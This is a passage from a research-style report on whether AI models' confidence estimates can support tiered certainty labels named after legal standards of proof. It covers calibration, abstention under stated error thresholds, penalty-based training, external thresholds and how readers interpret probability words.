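| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | 90% | 1 | 0% |

The single conjecture proves nothing. On the charts, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but the questions were deliberately simple, and three wrong answers out of 102 would not be very unusual even if its true accuracy were 99%. It did worse when it had to work out answers from financial documents, getting 82.9% right on the audit's imperfect automatic grading even with only the relevant documents to search. Sánchez also writes that models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. On the figures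 used here for the tiers, GPT-6 Luna's decisions would be labeled "beyond a reasonable doubt" when their accuracy justified only "clear and convincing".

Showing that more than 99% of a group of claims are true takes about ten times as much data as showing that more than 90% are. Suppose a developer checks claims from one group and finds that all of them are true. If only 90% of such claims were true, the chance of 29 in a row being true would be less than 5%, so 29 are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90%. Showing that it is above 99% takes 299 true claims in a row, or 473 claims in total if one is false. The claims must also be independent, and they must be of the same kind because calibration varies so much between subjects.

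Many models also use too coarse a scale. A model that goes straight from 95% to 100%, for example, cannot report 99%. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the figures from models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%, as were 61.1% of those from reasoning models.

Statistical adjustment can make a model's 99% claims reliable when those claims are numerical ranges. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models for ranges that should contain the true answer 99% of the time, and on average only 65% did. Adjusting the ranges with a method called conformal prediction brought the figure to 99%. But a claim such as "these medicines are safe together" can't be widened until it is reliable, as a range can.

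The evidence therefore supports using models' current estimates to sort claims into more and less likely ones. Where a developer has checked a model on the same kind of question, its estimates may be good enough to separate the preponderance tier from the clear and convincing tier. A 90% tier needs its own check, and this evidence does not establish a 99% tier for ordinary factual claims. Even the lowest tier can be unreliable on very hard problems, since ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave every conjecture at least a 50% chance but settled about one in ten.

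## Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model's confidence estimates can be accurate without affecting whether it answers. Suppose a developer instructs an assistant to state claims about medicines flatly only when its confidence is above 90%. This works only if the assistant can hold back, its confidence is roughly accurate, and it compares that confidence with the 90% threshold. Several research teams have tested whether models follow a threshold by stating one, or a penalty that implies one, and counting how often the models abstain.

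### Telling the model how errors are scored

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. A test that counts only right answers gives zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave even minimal credit for admitting doubt.

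Ranking models by accuracy alone can reward the less reliable one. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, because it declined most of the questions. Accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns t points. If abstaining earns 0.75, a model gains by answering only when it is more than 75% sure. This creates the same incentive as deducting L points for errors and giving zero for abstaining, with t = L/(1 + L) as before. When t is zero, the model is told to make its best guess. Under that instruction GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it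 was more cautious, not because it knew less.

Apart from zero, the thresholds Kalai and colleagues tested were 50%, 75% and 90%. These are close to the figures judges give for the three legal standards of proof, about 55%, 75% and 90%. The researchers don't compare their thresholds with the legal standards, and the match is probably a coincidence, but it makes their experiment a useful test of the gating version.

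In tests run in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the threshold rose. The table shows their average scores per question when an error loses one point, which corresponds to the 50% threshold. Always abstaining would score zero.

| Model | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated | Stated, with a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
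| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

In the consistency check, the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The check improved every model's score at every penalty. But under ordinary accuracy scoring, it lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a company that competed on accuracy would have a reason to leave the check out.

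At the 75% and 90% thresholds, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain from every question. A negative score means that the percentage of a model's answers that were correct was below the threshold. At the 90% threshold, more than one in ten of each model's answers were wrong. A flat statement from any of these models would not have deserved the highest tier on this kind of question.

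An overconfident model could get these negative scores even if it followed the rule perfectly. Kalai and colleagues interpret the scores as a sign of strong overconfidence, and the rise in abstention at higher thresholds is consistent with that interpretation.

Some models fail even at the lowest tier. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites an index that deducts one point for each error. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on it.

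### Penalties that changed almost nothing

In other tests, models barely responded to the stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built a test called RiskEval and ran it on ten models, most of them cheaper or open ones. The questions came from a very hard academic exam and from sets of graduate-level science questions and school mathematics problems. The prompt set a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer and let the model abstain for zero points. In some runs the model also had to state its confidence.

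A penalty of 100 implies a threshold of 99%, so a model should abstain from nearly every question on the hard exam. As the penalty grew, stated confidence stayed nearly flat, as it should, but abstention also stayed nearly flat when it should have risen.

GPT-5-nano shows the gap between stated confidence and behaviour most clearly. On the hard exam, penalties of 10 or more meant that the model should answer only if it was at least 91% confident, but its stated confidence averaged 51%. It made the choice that its stated confidence called for only 19% of the time. Wang and colleagues then told the model to use its stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, but its behaviour hardly changed.

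Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found much the same in 11 leading models answering mathematics, medicine and science questions, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for wrong answers. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 25, a model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong loses an average of 1.6 points per question (0.9 − 2.5).

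It isn't obvious why the four models in the SimpleQA experiment responded to the stated threshold and these didn't. The kind of question may matter, since SimpleQA asks for facts that a model either recalls or doesn't, while many questions in the other two tests require reasoning. Companies train models on reasoning problems by rewarding right answers, and Mohamadi and colleagues think this teaches models to answer regardless of what the prompt says about penalties.

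### Following the threshold part of the way

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured confidence and the decision to abstain separately. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions as multiple choice, with four options and no way to abstain. They measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave to the options, adjusted using a separate set of questions. They then asked the same questions again and told the model to answer only if it was more than T% sure, and otherwise to ask a better-informed model for advice. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

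GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold T rose, and more often on questions where its confidence had been low. So it used both numbers, but it combined them badly. At 80% confidence it should answer whenever T is below 80, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer when T was about 46.

Kumaran and colleagues fitted a rule to the model's behaviour in which one point of confidence offsets 1.8 points of threshold. Under that rule, when the model is 60% confident, it is equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 10%. A model that followed the instruction would never abstain at that threshold on a four-option question, because the likeliest option always has at least a 25% chance of being correct. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%.

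The same instruction produced different behaviour in other models. A one-point increase in confidence offset an increase in the threshold of about 1.5 points in a Qwen model, 1.05 in DeepSeek's and 0.66 in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The original wording also had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question when the threshold was 100%. A developer could also test paraphrases, but might have to repeat the process for every new model.

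Confidence seems to drive the decision to abstain, at least in Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues altered the model's internal activity in the direction that distinguishes confident answers from doubtful ones. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed it toward doubt and 7.0% of the time when they pushed it toward confidence. This suggests that these models have trouble following a stated threshold less because of their confidence than because they can't reliably move the cut-off when the user or developer asks.

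### Caution without a threshold

A model can abstain often because of how the prompt is worded rather than because it is following the stated threshold. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four small open models, applying the rubric from the SimpleQA experiment to other short factual questions. Half of the prompts included an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

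| Prompt | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rubric and the extra line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered abstention, both with the line (by 0.8 percentage points) and without it. A developer who tested only the 90% threshold with the extra line would see 92% abstention and might conclude that the models were applying a strict standard.

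Abstention was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested four other models that abstained 38% to 66% of the time with the line, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

The models' decisions were also inconsistent. If a model's beliefs don't change, it should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one. With the rubric alone, models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst model did it on 40%.

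Moon then gave the models the probability, so that they no longer had to estimate it. Moon showed each model its own answer, told it that the answer had, for example, a 70% chance of being right, and asked whether to give it. At 70%, the model should say yes if the threshold is 50% and no if it is 90%. On a scale where a model that follows the threshold perfectly scores 1 and one that ignores it scores 0, the small models averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt contained only the numbers and no actual question.

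Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger model, could partly apply the rule when Moon supplied the probability, scoring 0.46. It hardly applied the rule to its own uncertainty, abstaining on its own answers only 3.4 points more often at the 90% threshold than at the 50% threshold.

Minor changes to the prompt mattered more than the threshold. At 75%, a line permitting abstention without any threshold produced 55% abstention, while a line asking for a short reply produced 9%. The models were small, and Moon found that larger models responded more in three model families, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to the best commercial assistants.

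Better prompts can make abstention more useful without making models follow the threshold. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models for their confidence, stated what each outcome would earn, and added principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4. Compared with abstaining, a wrong answer is therefore 1.4 points worse and a right one 0.6 better, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above 1.4/(1.4 + 0.6), or 70%.

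On questions about obscure facts, this prompt cut the share that GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong from 53% to 36%. Its accuracy of about 64% was still below the 70% that the payoffs require. The model would have scored about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by always abstaining.

None of these experiments used the names of the legal standards in their prompts. Telling a model to meet "proof beyond a reasonable doubt" might well make it more cautious, but that alone wouldn't show that it distinguishes between the standards. To test that, a developer would have to change only the name of the standard and check whether the model abstains more under the highest standard than under the middle one.

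### Training one model for each penalty

If models don't follow a threshold stated in a prompt, a developer can try to train them to. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which rewards guessing, as accuracy tests do. Mohamadi and colleagues instead gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer, and trained a separate model for each value of L.

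This worked well on a set of hard mathematics problems. The table shows three of the models trained from Qwen3.5-4B, with scores calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Average score if L is 1 | Average score if L is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

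The models trained with penalties of 1 and 10 each do best when errors carry the penalty they were trained with. The strictest model abstained on about a third of the problems, but about 96% of the answers it gave were right, above the 91% that its penalty requires. The trade-off also held when Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on one set of medical exam questions and tested them on another.

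Too high a penalty can make a model useless. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain every time, because that was the safest way to avoid losing points.

These results give a practical reason for having a few tiers, which the error-cost argument alone didn't provide. A developer can't train a separate model for every possible threshold, but could train three. The developer could also use them for the labelling version, by giving each claim the tier of the strictest model that asserts it. However, the developer would have to run and update three models, and nobody has shown that this works for long answers with dozens of claims.

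### Training one model for every threshold

A single model that adjusts to whatever threshold appears in the prompt would be more convenient, but researchers have had much less success with this approach. Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model by varying the penalty during training. It became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it didn't match the separate models.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a worse result with a similar method. They picked a random threshold for each training problem, stated it in the prompt, and set the penalty to match. The trained model refused about as often whatever the threshold was. It also refused too often at a threshold of zero, when it should always have answered.

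Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found that the way training compares responses may explain why models respond so little to a stated threshold. Their method sampled eight responses to a question and compared each one's score with the average of the others. If all eight are answers, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount and the comparisons don't change, so the model learns about the threshold only when some of the eight are abstentions. After training, raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions their model answered by only two percentage points. A comparison model, trained with a penalty that ignored the stated threshold, changed by about as much.

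Moon tried a more direct method on a small model, OLMo 3 7B. Moon trained it on examples of which questions to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%, based on an adjusted estimate of its confidence. The model then answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 50%. It should have answered more at 30%, a threshold it hadn't seen, but it answered only 17%. Training on four thresholds corrected this, and the model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

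Even so, the model trained on four thresholds mostly stopped abstaining when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, answering 93% of questions at the 75% threshold. Users often ask for short answers, and a safeguard that fails when they do would be worse than none if the developer relied on it. Moon also tried the method on a second small model, which did better than always abstaining at an unseen threshold of 75%, so this kind of training doesn't always fail.

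### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also leave the comparison to an ordinary program. The model always produces its best answer, and the program decides whether the user sees it, in four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The model, or a separate one, gives a confidence score for that answer.
3. The program uses questions with known answers to adjust the score, so that it matches how often such answers are right.
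4. It shows the answer if the probability is above t, and otherwise reports that the assistant doesn't know.

With this arrangement, a stricter threshold can never let more answers through, regardless of the prompt. The developer can change t without retraining, and could set a different t for quiz questions than for questions about medicines.

Applying a threshold without first adjusting the model's stated confidence loses much of the benefit. Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to the unadjusted confidence that the RiskEval models stated. On the hard exam with high penalties, all ten models scored better than when they decided for themselves, but still below zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored lowest, stated an average confidence of 85% and had a calibration error of about 73 points.

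Moon included the adjustment. Across the 12 small models, the program let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Those answers were right 71%, 82% and 89% of the time, which is above the first two thresholds and about level with the third. The adjustment needs a modest number of questions with known answers. For OLMo 3 7B at a threshold of 75%, 100 questions were too few to beat always abstaining, but 200 were enough.

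A program that enforces a threshold will withhold good answers if their confidence scores are too low. Terven and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B whether each of its own answers was true and adjusted the resulting scores. At a threshold of 85%, only two of 2,000 answers passed. They then trained a separate "selector" on 8,000 of the model's answers, marked right or wrong. With the selector's scores, about 21% of answers passed the same threshold, and 89% of those were right. Both methods scored the same answers, so the gain came entirely from better confidence scores.

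Wu and colleagues improved the scores by training the model to state its confidence honestly. They imagined applying every possible threshold to the stated confidence p, and averaged the resulting rewards. The average comes to 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

2pq − p² = q² − (q − p)².

The model's average score is highest when it states its true chance of being correct. If that chance is 70%, it scores 0.49 on average by saying 70% and about 0.43 by saying 95%. The model is not given a threshold during training; a program applies one afterwards.

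On very hard mathematics problems, this raised the small Qwen model's AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.72 to 0.90. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.71, though it solved more of the problems than the small model did.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant aimed more directly at deciding which answers to let through. It rewards confidence scores that let through as many answers as possible without exceeding the user's chosen risk, judged over a whole set of questions. Another reward encourages finely graded scores, which might help with the highest tier, where many models' scores are too coarse.

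Training a separate model for each penalty may still be better when errors are heavily penalised. On the mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with one that was trained to state its confidence and had a threshold applied afterwards. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and the separate models did better as the penalty rose. However, an external threshold is much easier to adjust, and its behaviour is easier to check.

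### Guaranteeing a limit on errors

Conformal methods guarantee a particular error rate, while the methods described so far only aim at a threshold. Epstein and colleagues used a conformal method to widen numerical ranges until they were reliable. If a claim can't be widened, the method can make the assistant abstain instead.

In a simple version, the developer takes n questions with known answers and chooses the lowest confidence cut-off for which

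(wrong answers shown + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit the developer wants. With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the cut-off may let through up to 49 wrong answers. On new questions of the same kind, the chance that the assistant shows a wrong answer is then at most 5% on average. This holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. Poor scores only make the assistant abstain more.

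However, Terven and colleagues point out that the limit applies to the chance of showing a wrong answer across all questions, including those on which the assistant abstains. The tiers depend instead on how often flat statements are true, which is what a user reading one wants to know. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions and shows 50 wrong answers, which is within the 5% limit. If it answered 500 questions, 90% of its answers were right, but if it answered only 100, just 50% were.

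A developer could set a stricter limit to allow for this. If the assistant answers about half of the questions, a limit of 5% of all questions corresponds to about 10% of its answers. But the share it answers depends on the cut-off and on the questions, so the developer would have to check that share too.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over the whole set. An assistant could stay within 5% while being nearly perfect on dates and much worse on drug interactions. Calibrating each subject separately would avoid that if the developer has enough checked claims in each.

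### New kinds of questions

Conformal guarantees assume that the new questions and the old ones are drawn at random from the same pool. Statistical adjustment of confidence relies on a similar assumption, and the experiments show what can happen when it fails.

Moon adjusted the small models' confidence on TriviaQA, then applied the same adjustment to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. At a threshold of 75%, the program let through 29% of answers and did worse than the simple "I abstain" line. The models would have scored better by abstaining throughout. When the adjustment was made on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but safe, and at a threshold of 50% it beat the "I abstain" line.

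The selector that Terven and colleagues trained had the same problem. They calibrated it on TriviaQA and then tested it on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. At the 85% threshold, only 66% of the answers it let through were graded correct. This was partly because automatic grading marks an answer wrong if the wording doesn't match. After a person checked some of the grading, the selector's overall score across the two thresholds tested came close to the score for always abstaining, but still didn't clearly beat it.

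Wu and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer and describe calibration as a skill that carries over between subjects. On SimpleQA, their mathematics-trained model's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, and its calibration error fell from 82 points to 46. The higher AUROC suggests some transfer. But the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, and with an error of 46 points, its stated confidence was still far too high for any tier.

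An external threshold suits drug interactions better than accusations against named people. A developer can collect a few hundred questions about interactions that researchers have already settled, use them to adjust the model's confidence, and repeat the process when users start asking about new medicines. Few accusations have been settled, and those are probably unlike the rest because there was enough evidence to settle them.

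### Models released since mid-2026

No published tests of this kind seem to cover models released since mid-2026. Newer models may follow thresholds better, especially if companies have begun to train them with scoring that penalises errors. They may also have become more accurate without becoming more responsive to the threshold, which would raise their scores and hide the problem.

The check is cheap enough to run on each new model. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on the whole SimpleQA experiment, which covered four models. Moon recommends reporting how often the model abstains, whether its decisions change consistently with the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer. For the gating version, developers should also report what share of answers at each tier are correct, measured on the subjects where they plan to use it.

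## How readers understand graded statements of certainty

Suppose a developer has checked that 92% of the medical claims an assistant calls "very likely" are true. A user who takes "very likely" to mean 70%, and who needs to be 75% sure before acting, will not act on these claims. A 75% threshold means that acting on a false claim loses three times as much as acting on a true one gains. If acting on a true claim gains one point, this user would gain an average of 0.68 points per claim by acting (0.92 − 3 × 0.08). The user misses this benefit even though the assistant judged its evidence correctly.

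### What people take probability words to mean

Misreadings of that size are common. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, asked 556 Americans what probabilities the climate panel's sentences conveyed. The panel uses "very likely" for anything above 90%, but readers typically took it to mean roughly 65% to 75%, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. Readers hardly distinguished between the milder words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, give the average readings as 54% for "likely", which officially means above 66%, and 44% for "unlikely", which officially means below 33%.

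People's readings also varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change. Distrust of a medicine may similarly affect how an assistant's users read statements of certainty about it.

Putting the numbers beside the words helped somewhat. In the 2012 experiment, 21% of answers fell within the official range when people saw only the words, and 30% did when the range followed in brackets. A separate table of definitions didn't help (19%). A later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 24 countries and 17 languages, and Verma, Howgego and Padma report that brackets raised the share of correct readings from 27% to 40%. David Budescu, who led both studies, told them that some people may have let their own views of the climate influence their estimates, although the researchers had asked only what the authors meant.

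N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of the panel's summaries, saw no reason to change the descriptions, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and raised no serious objection. The lack of objections isn't very reassuring, because someone who reads "very likely" as 70% doesn't know there is anything to object to.

The panel's ranges overlap, so a 95% chance is officially both "likely" and "very likely", which may confuse people. The ranges that US intelligence analysts use don't overlap. Wintle and colleagues tested them on 924 people, mostly Australians, who read sentences from intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what each probability word meant. The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, and the official range was 5% to 20%, the two shared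 10 points of a 19-point span, an overlap of 53%.

| Where readers could find the numbers | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that appeared under the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of the people with the link or the pop-up box ever used it. If a developer explained the tiers on a help page, many users would probably never learn what they mean. The number has to appear next to the label, which fits the finding that mock jurors respond to numerical definitions of the standards of proof.

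Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, also suggested moving the official cut-offs to where people already put them. When he and his colleagues re-scored the same British and Australian answers against cut-offs derived from American usage, the share of correct readings rose from 26% to around 40%. This would be hard to do with the legal tiers, because Simon and Mahan's jurors in Illinois wanted almost as much certainty for a civil verdict as for a criminal one, which leaves hardly any room for a cut-off between the two.

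Readers can also draw different conclusions from phrases that express the same probability. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although other people had given the two phrases the same probability. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) ran eight experiments with 4,150 people and found that they inferred less scientific agreement from negative terms such as "unlikely" than from positive ones such as "a small probability". An assistant warning about two medicines should therefore probably say that there is a small chance of a dangerous interaction, not that one is unlikely.

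### "A reasonable degree of scientific certainty"

Lawyers in many American courts ask expert witnesses whether they hold an opinion "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", a legal-sounding phrase that has never had an agreed meaning.

The phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" grew out of a rule about damages. Temple Law's *Unreasonable Certainty* (2016) quotes an Illinois decision of 1897 under which an injured person could recover for a permanent disability only if it was "reasonably certain to result" from the injury. The rule kept juries from awarding money for speculative future harm. Lawyers and courts later used similar words about the causes of past events. In *Herbst v. Levy* (1935), a lawyer asked an expert whether he could determine "with reasonable scientific certainty" why a boat had capsized, though the lawyer wasn't required to use those words. In 1969, a federal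 appeals court wrote that judges should generally admit an expert's answer if the expert believed it was reasonably certain, but it didn't explain how certain that was.

In March 2016, the National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body, recommended that the legal profession stop requiring the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty". Like the American Law Institute, it objected that scientists have no such standard. It also objected that the word "scientific" lends an opinion the authority of tested research. Jurors might confuse the phrase with proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and they would struggle to understand an expert who was reasonably certain that a piece of evidence "probably" came from a particular source. The Commission wanted experts to describe the examination, the uncertainty in their measurements or data, and the basis for their opinion and its limits.

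The Justice Department largely agreed. According to *Uncertainty Ahead* (Weiss and LaPorte, 2018), in a memorandum issued on 6 September 2016, the Attorney General's office told the department's laboratories to make sure their examiners stopped using the phrase, and asked federal prosecutors to avoid it unless a judge or the law required it. The memorandum didn't bind the states, and in 2018 lawyers still used the phrase daily in state and local courts.

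Weiss and LaPorte also show that "reasonable certainty" can be read in two very different ways. *Black's Law Dictionary* defines the medical version as meaning that something more likely than not caused the injury, which is the civil standard. Jurors in a criminal trial may take the phrase to mean the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The judges' average figures were about 55% for the civil standard and 90% for the criminal one.

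The Commission's objections don't all apply equally to an AI's claims. A developer can set and publish a threshold for each tier, which nobody did for "reasonable certainty". That phrase also expressed only one level of certainty, and many expert witnesses used it because a court or lawyer expected it, so it did little to distinguish confident experts from hesitant ones. With tiers, the stated level of certainty would at least vary from claim to claim.

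Readers are at greater risk of confusing a label with a standard of proof when the label uses the standard's own name. A reader who sees "beyond a reasonable doubt" beside the claim that a broker committed fraud may well think that a court has convicted her. This seems a strong reason not to use the legal names for accusations at all. A claim about two medicines has no verdict for readers to imagine, so the main danger is that the label gives the claim the authority of a legal procedure it never went through.

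All of this is based on expert judgment. When Weiss and LaPorte wrote, no study had tested whether the phrase misled anyone. They describe mock trials in which the psychologist Nicholas Schweitzer found that an expert's experience and confident manner did the most to make testimony credible. When the expert conceded that the analysis might contain errors, jurors gave less weight to bite-mark evidence but found fingerprint evidence more credible.

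### What people infer from an AI's wording

How an assistant words its answers matters in a similar way. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. For each of 40 answers, each person saw the question and the model's explanation, but not its internal confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

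When people read the models' normal explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is chance, the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's estimates scored about 0.59 or 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. This is a problem for the gating version, because if an assistant answered a quiz question by flatly stating a date it was 55% confident in, users would probably think it was much more confident than that.

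In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's estimates rose clearly at each step, so they understood the wording. But longer explanations also raised their estimates, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long, fluent answer might therefore raise readers' confidence even when its tier label is low.

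The researchers then worked out what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence, with one cut-off between "not sure" and "somewhat sure" and another between "somewhat sure" and "sure". They kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to fit, so nobody saw a matched set of answers. This was in effect a test of the labelling version with plain English in place of legal terms, and it went fairly well. People's estimates moved closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

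However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people which answer is correct. A user who can check with a pharmacist is better placed to find out than someone guessing at a physics question, so these experiments may understate the value of honest labels.

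### Hedges in the right and the wrong places

Newer work suggests that the benefit depends almost entirely on which claims are hedged. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person describes a piece, and an AI picks one and places it. The person can't see the AI's board. Participants judged whether the AI had chosen the intended piece and said how they would respond.

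Participants who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of the wrong moves, and their judgments of right and wrong were no better than chance. Others saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and hedged on moves the researchers knew were wrong. They accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

Because no real assistant can identify its wrong moves with certainty, Poelitz and colleagues also placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which separated wrong moves from right ones only slightly better than chance (about 0.55). People deferred to these hedges without making better decisions, and the researchers concluded that such hedges can do more harm than good. The three models, including GPT-5.5, also rarely expressed doubt unprompted, asking for clarification after 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions.

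Researchers disagree about what an experiment on hedged AI answers found. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), people saw AI answers with and without hedges. Poelitz and colleagues say the hedges made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy, while *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) says first-person hedges reduced reliance on wrong answers. In both accounts, people relied on the AI less when it hedged.

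Hedging every answer can leave users worse off. Suppose that 80 of an assistant's 100 claims are true and users rely on all of them, but when the assistant hedges everything, they drop a third of the claims at random. If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the users' total falls from 60 points to 40. If a false claim does nine times as much harm, their loss shrinks from 100 points to about 67, but they would have done better still to rely on none. Blanket hedging therefore helps only where people were already relying on the assistant too much, and even there it is a clumsy remedy. It also makes hedges uninformative, because a doubtful claim then sounds the same as a solid one.

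*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* cites one study in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to more user trust, more satisfaction and better performance than overconfident or underconfident wording.

Labels may also change how much people check an AI's answers, sometimes for the worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment that varied where an AI's uncertainty appeared. Marks on individual pieces of words made people agree with the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. A rating for the whole answer made people less sure of their own final answers. Marks on the relations asserted in an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's own report of its uncertainty. A tier label with that effect would reduce checking when the label was the only safeguard left.

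The effect of displayed certainty can also be small. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high, and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. All of these were controlled studies, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that real conversations mix many cues, and that citations can increase trust even when they support a claim poorly.

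### Readers outside the United States

Nobody seems to have surveyed whether people in other countries know the American tiers, but there is good reason to doubt that they do. England and Wales have no middle tier, so an English reader would learn from "clear and convincing evidence" only that the evidence is good. That reader might guess the order of the three labels correctly and still not know how far apart they are.

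Even ordinary probability words lose some of their meaning between countries. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations departed much further from the climate panel's definitions than British readers' did, and varied more. Translated legal terms could lose more, because they refer to institutions that the reader's country may not have. Budescu reports that in the 24-country study, adding numbers to the words made people's interpretations more alike across languages.

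### An experiment on legal labels

No published study appears to have tested AI answers labeled with legal standards of proof. The closest work uses other labels, such as "sure" and "not sure" (Steyvers and colleagues) or factuality indicators for chatbots (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026).

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would collect an assistant's claims on subjects where the truth is known, after adjusting its confidence to match its accuracy. Each participant would see the same claims in one of six versions.

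| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No label | How people read the bare claim |
| "Clear and convincing" | What the legal name conveys by itself |
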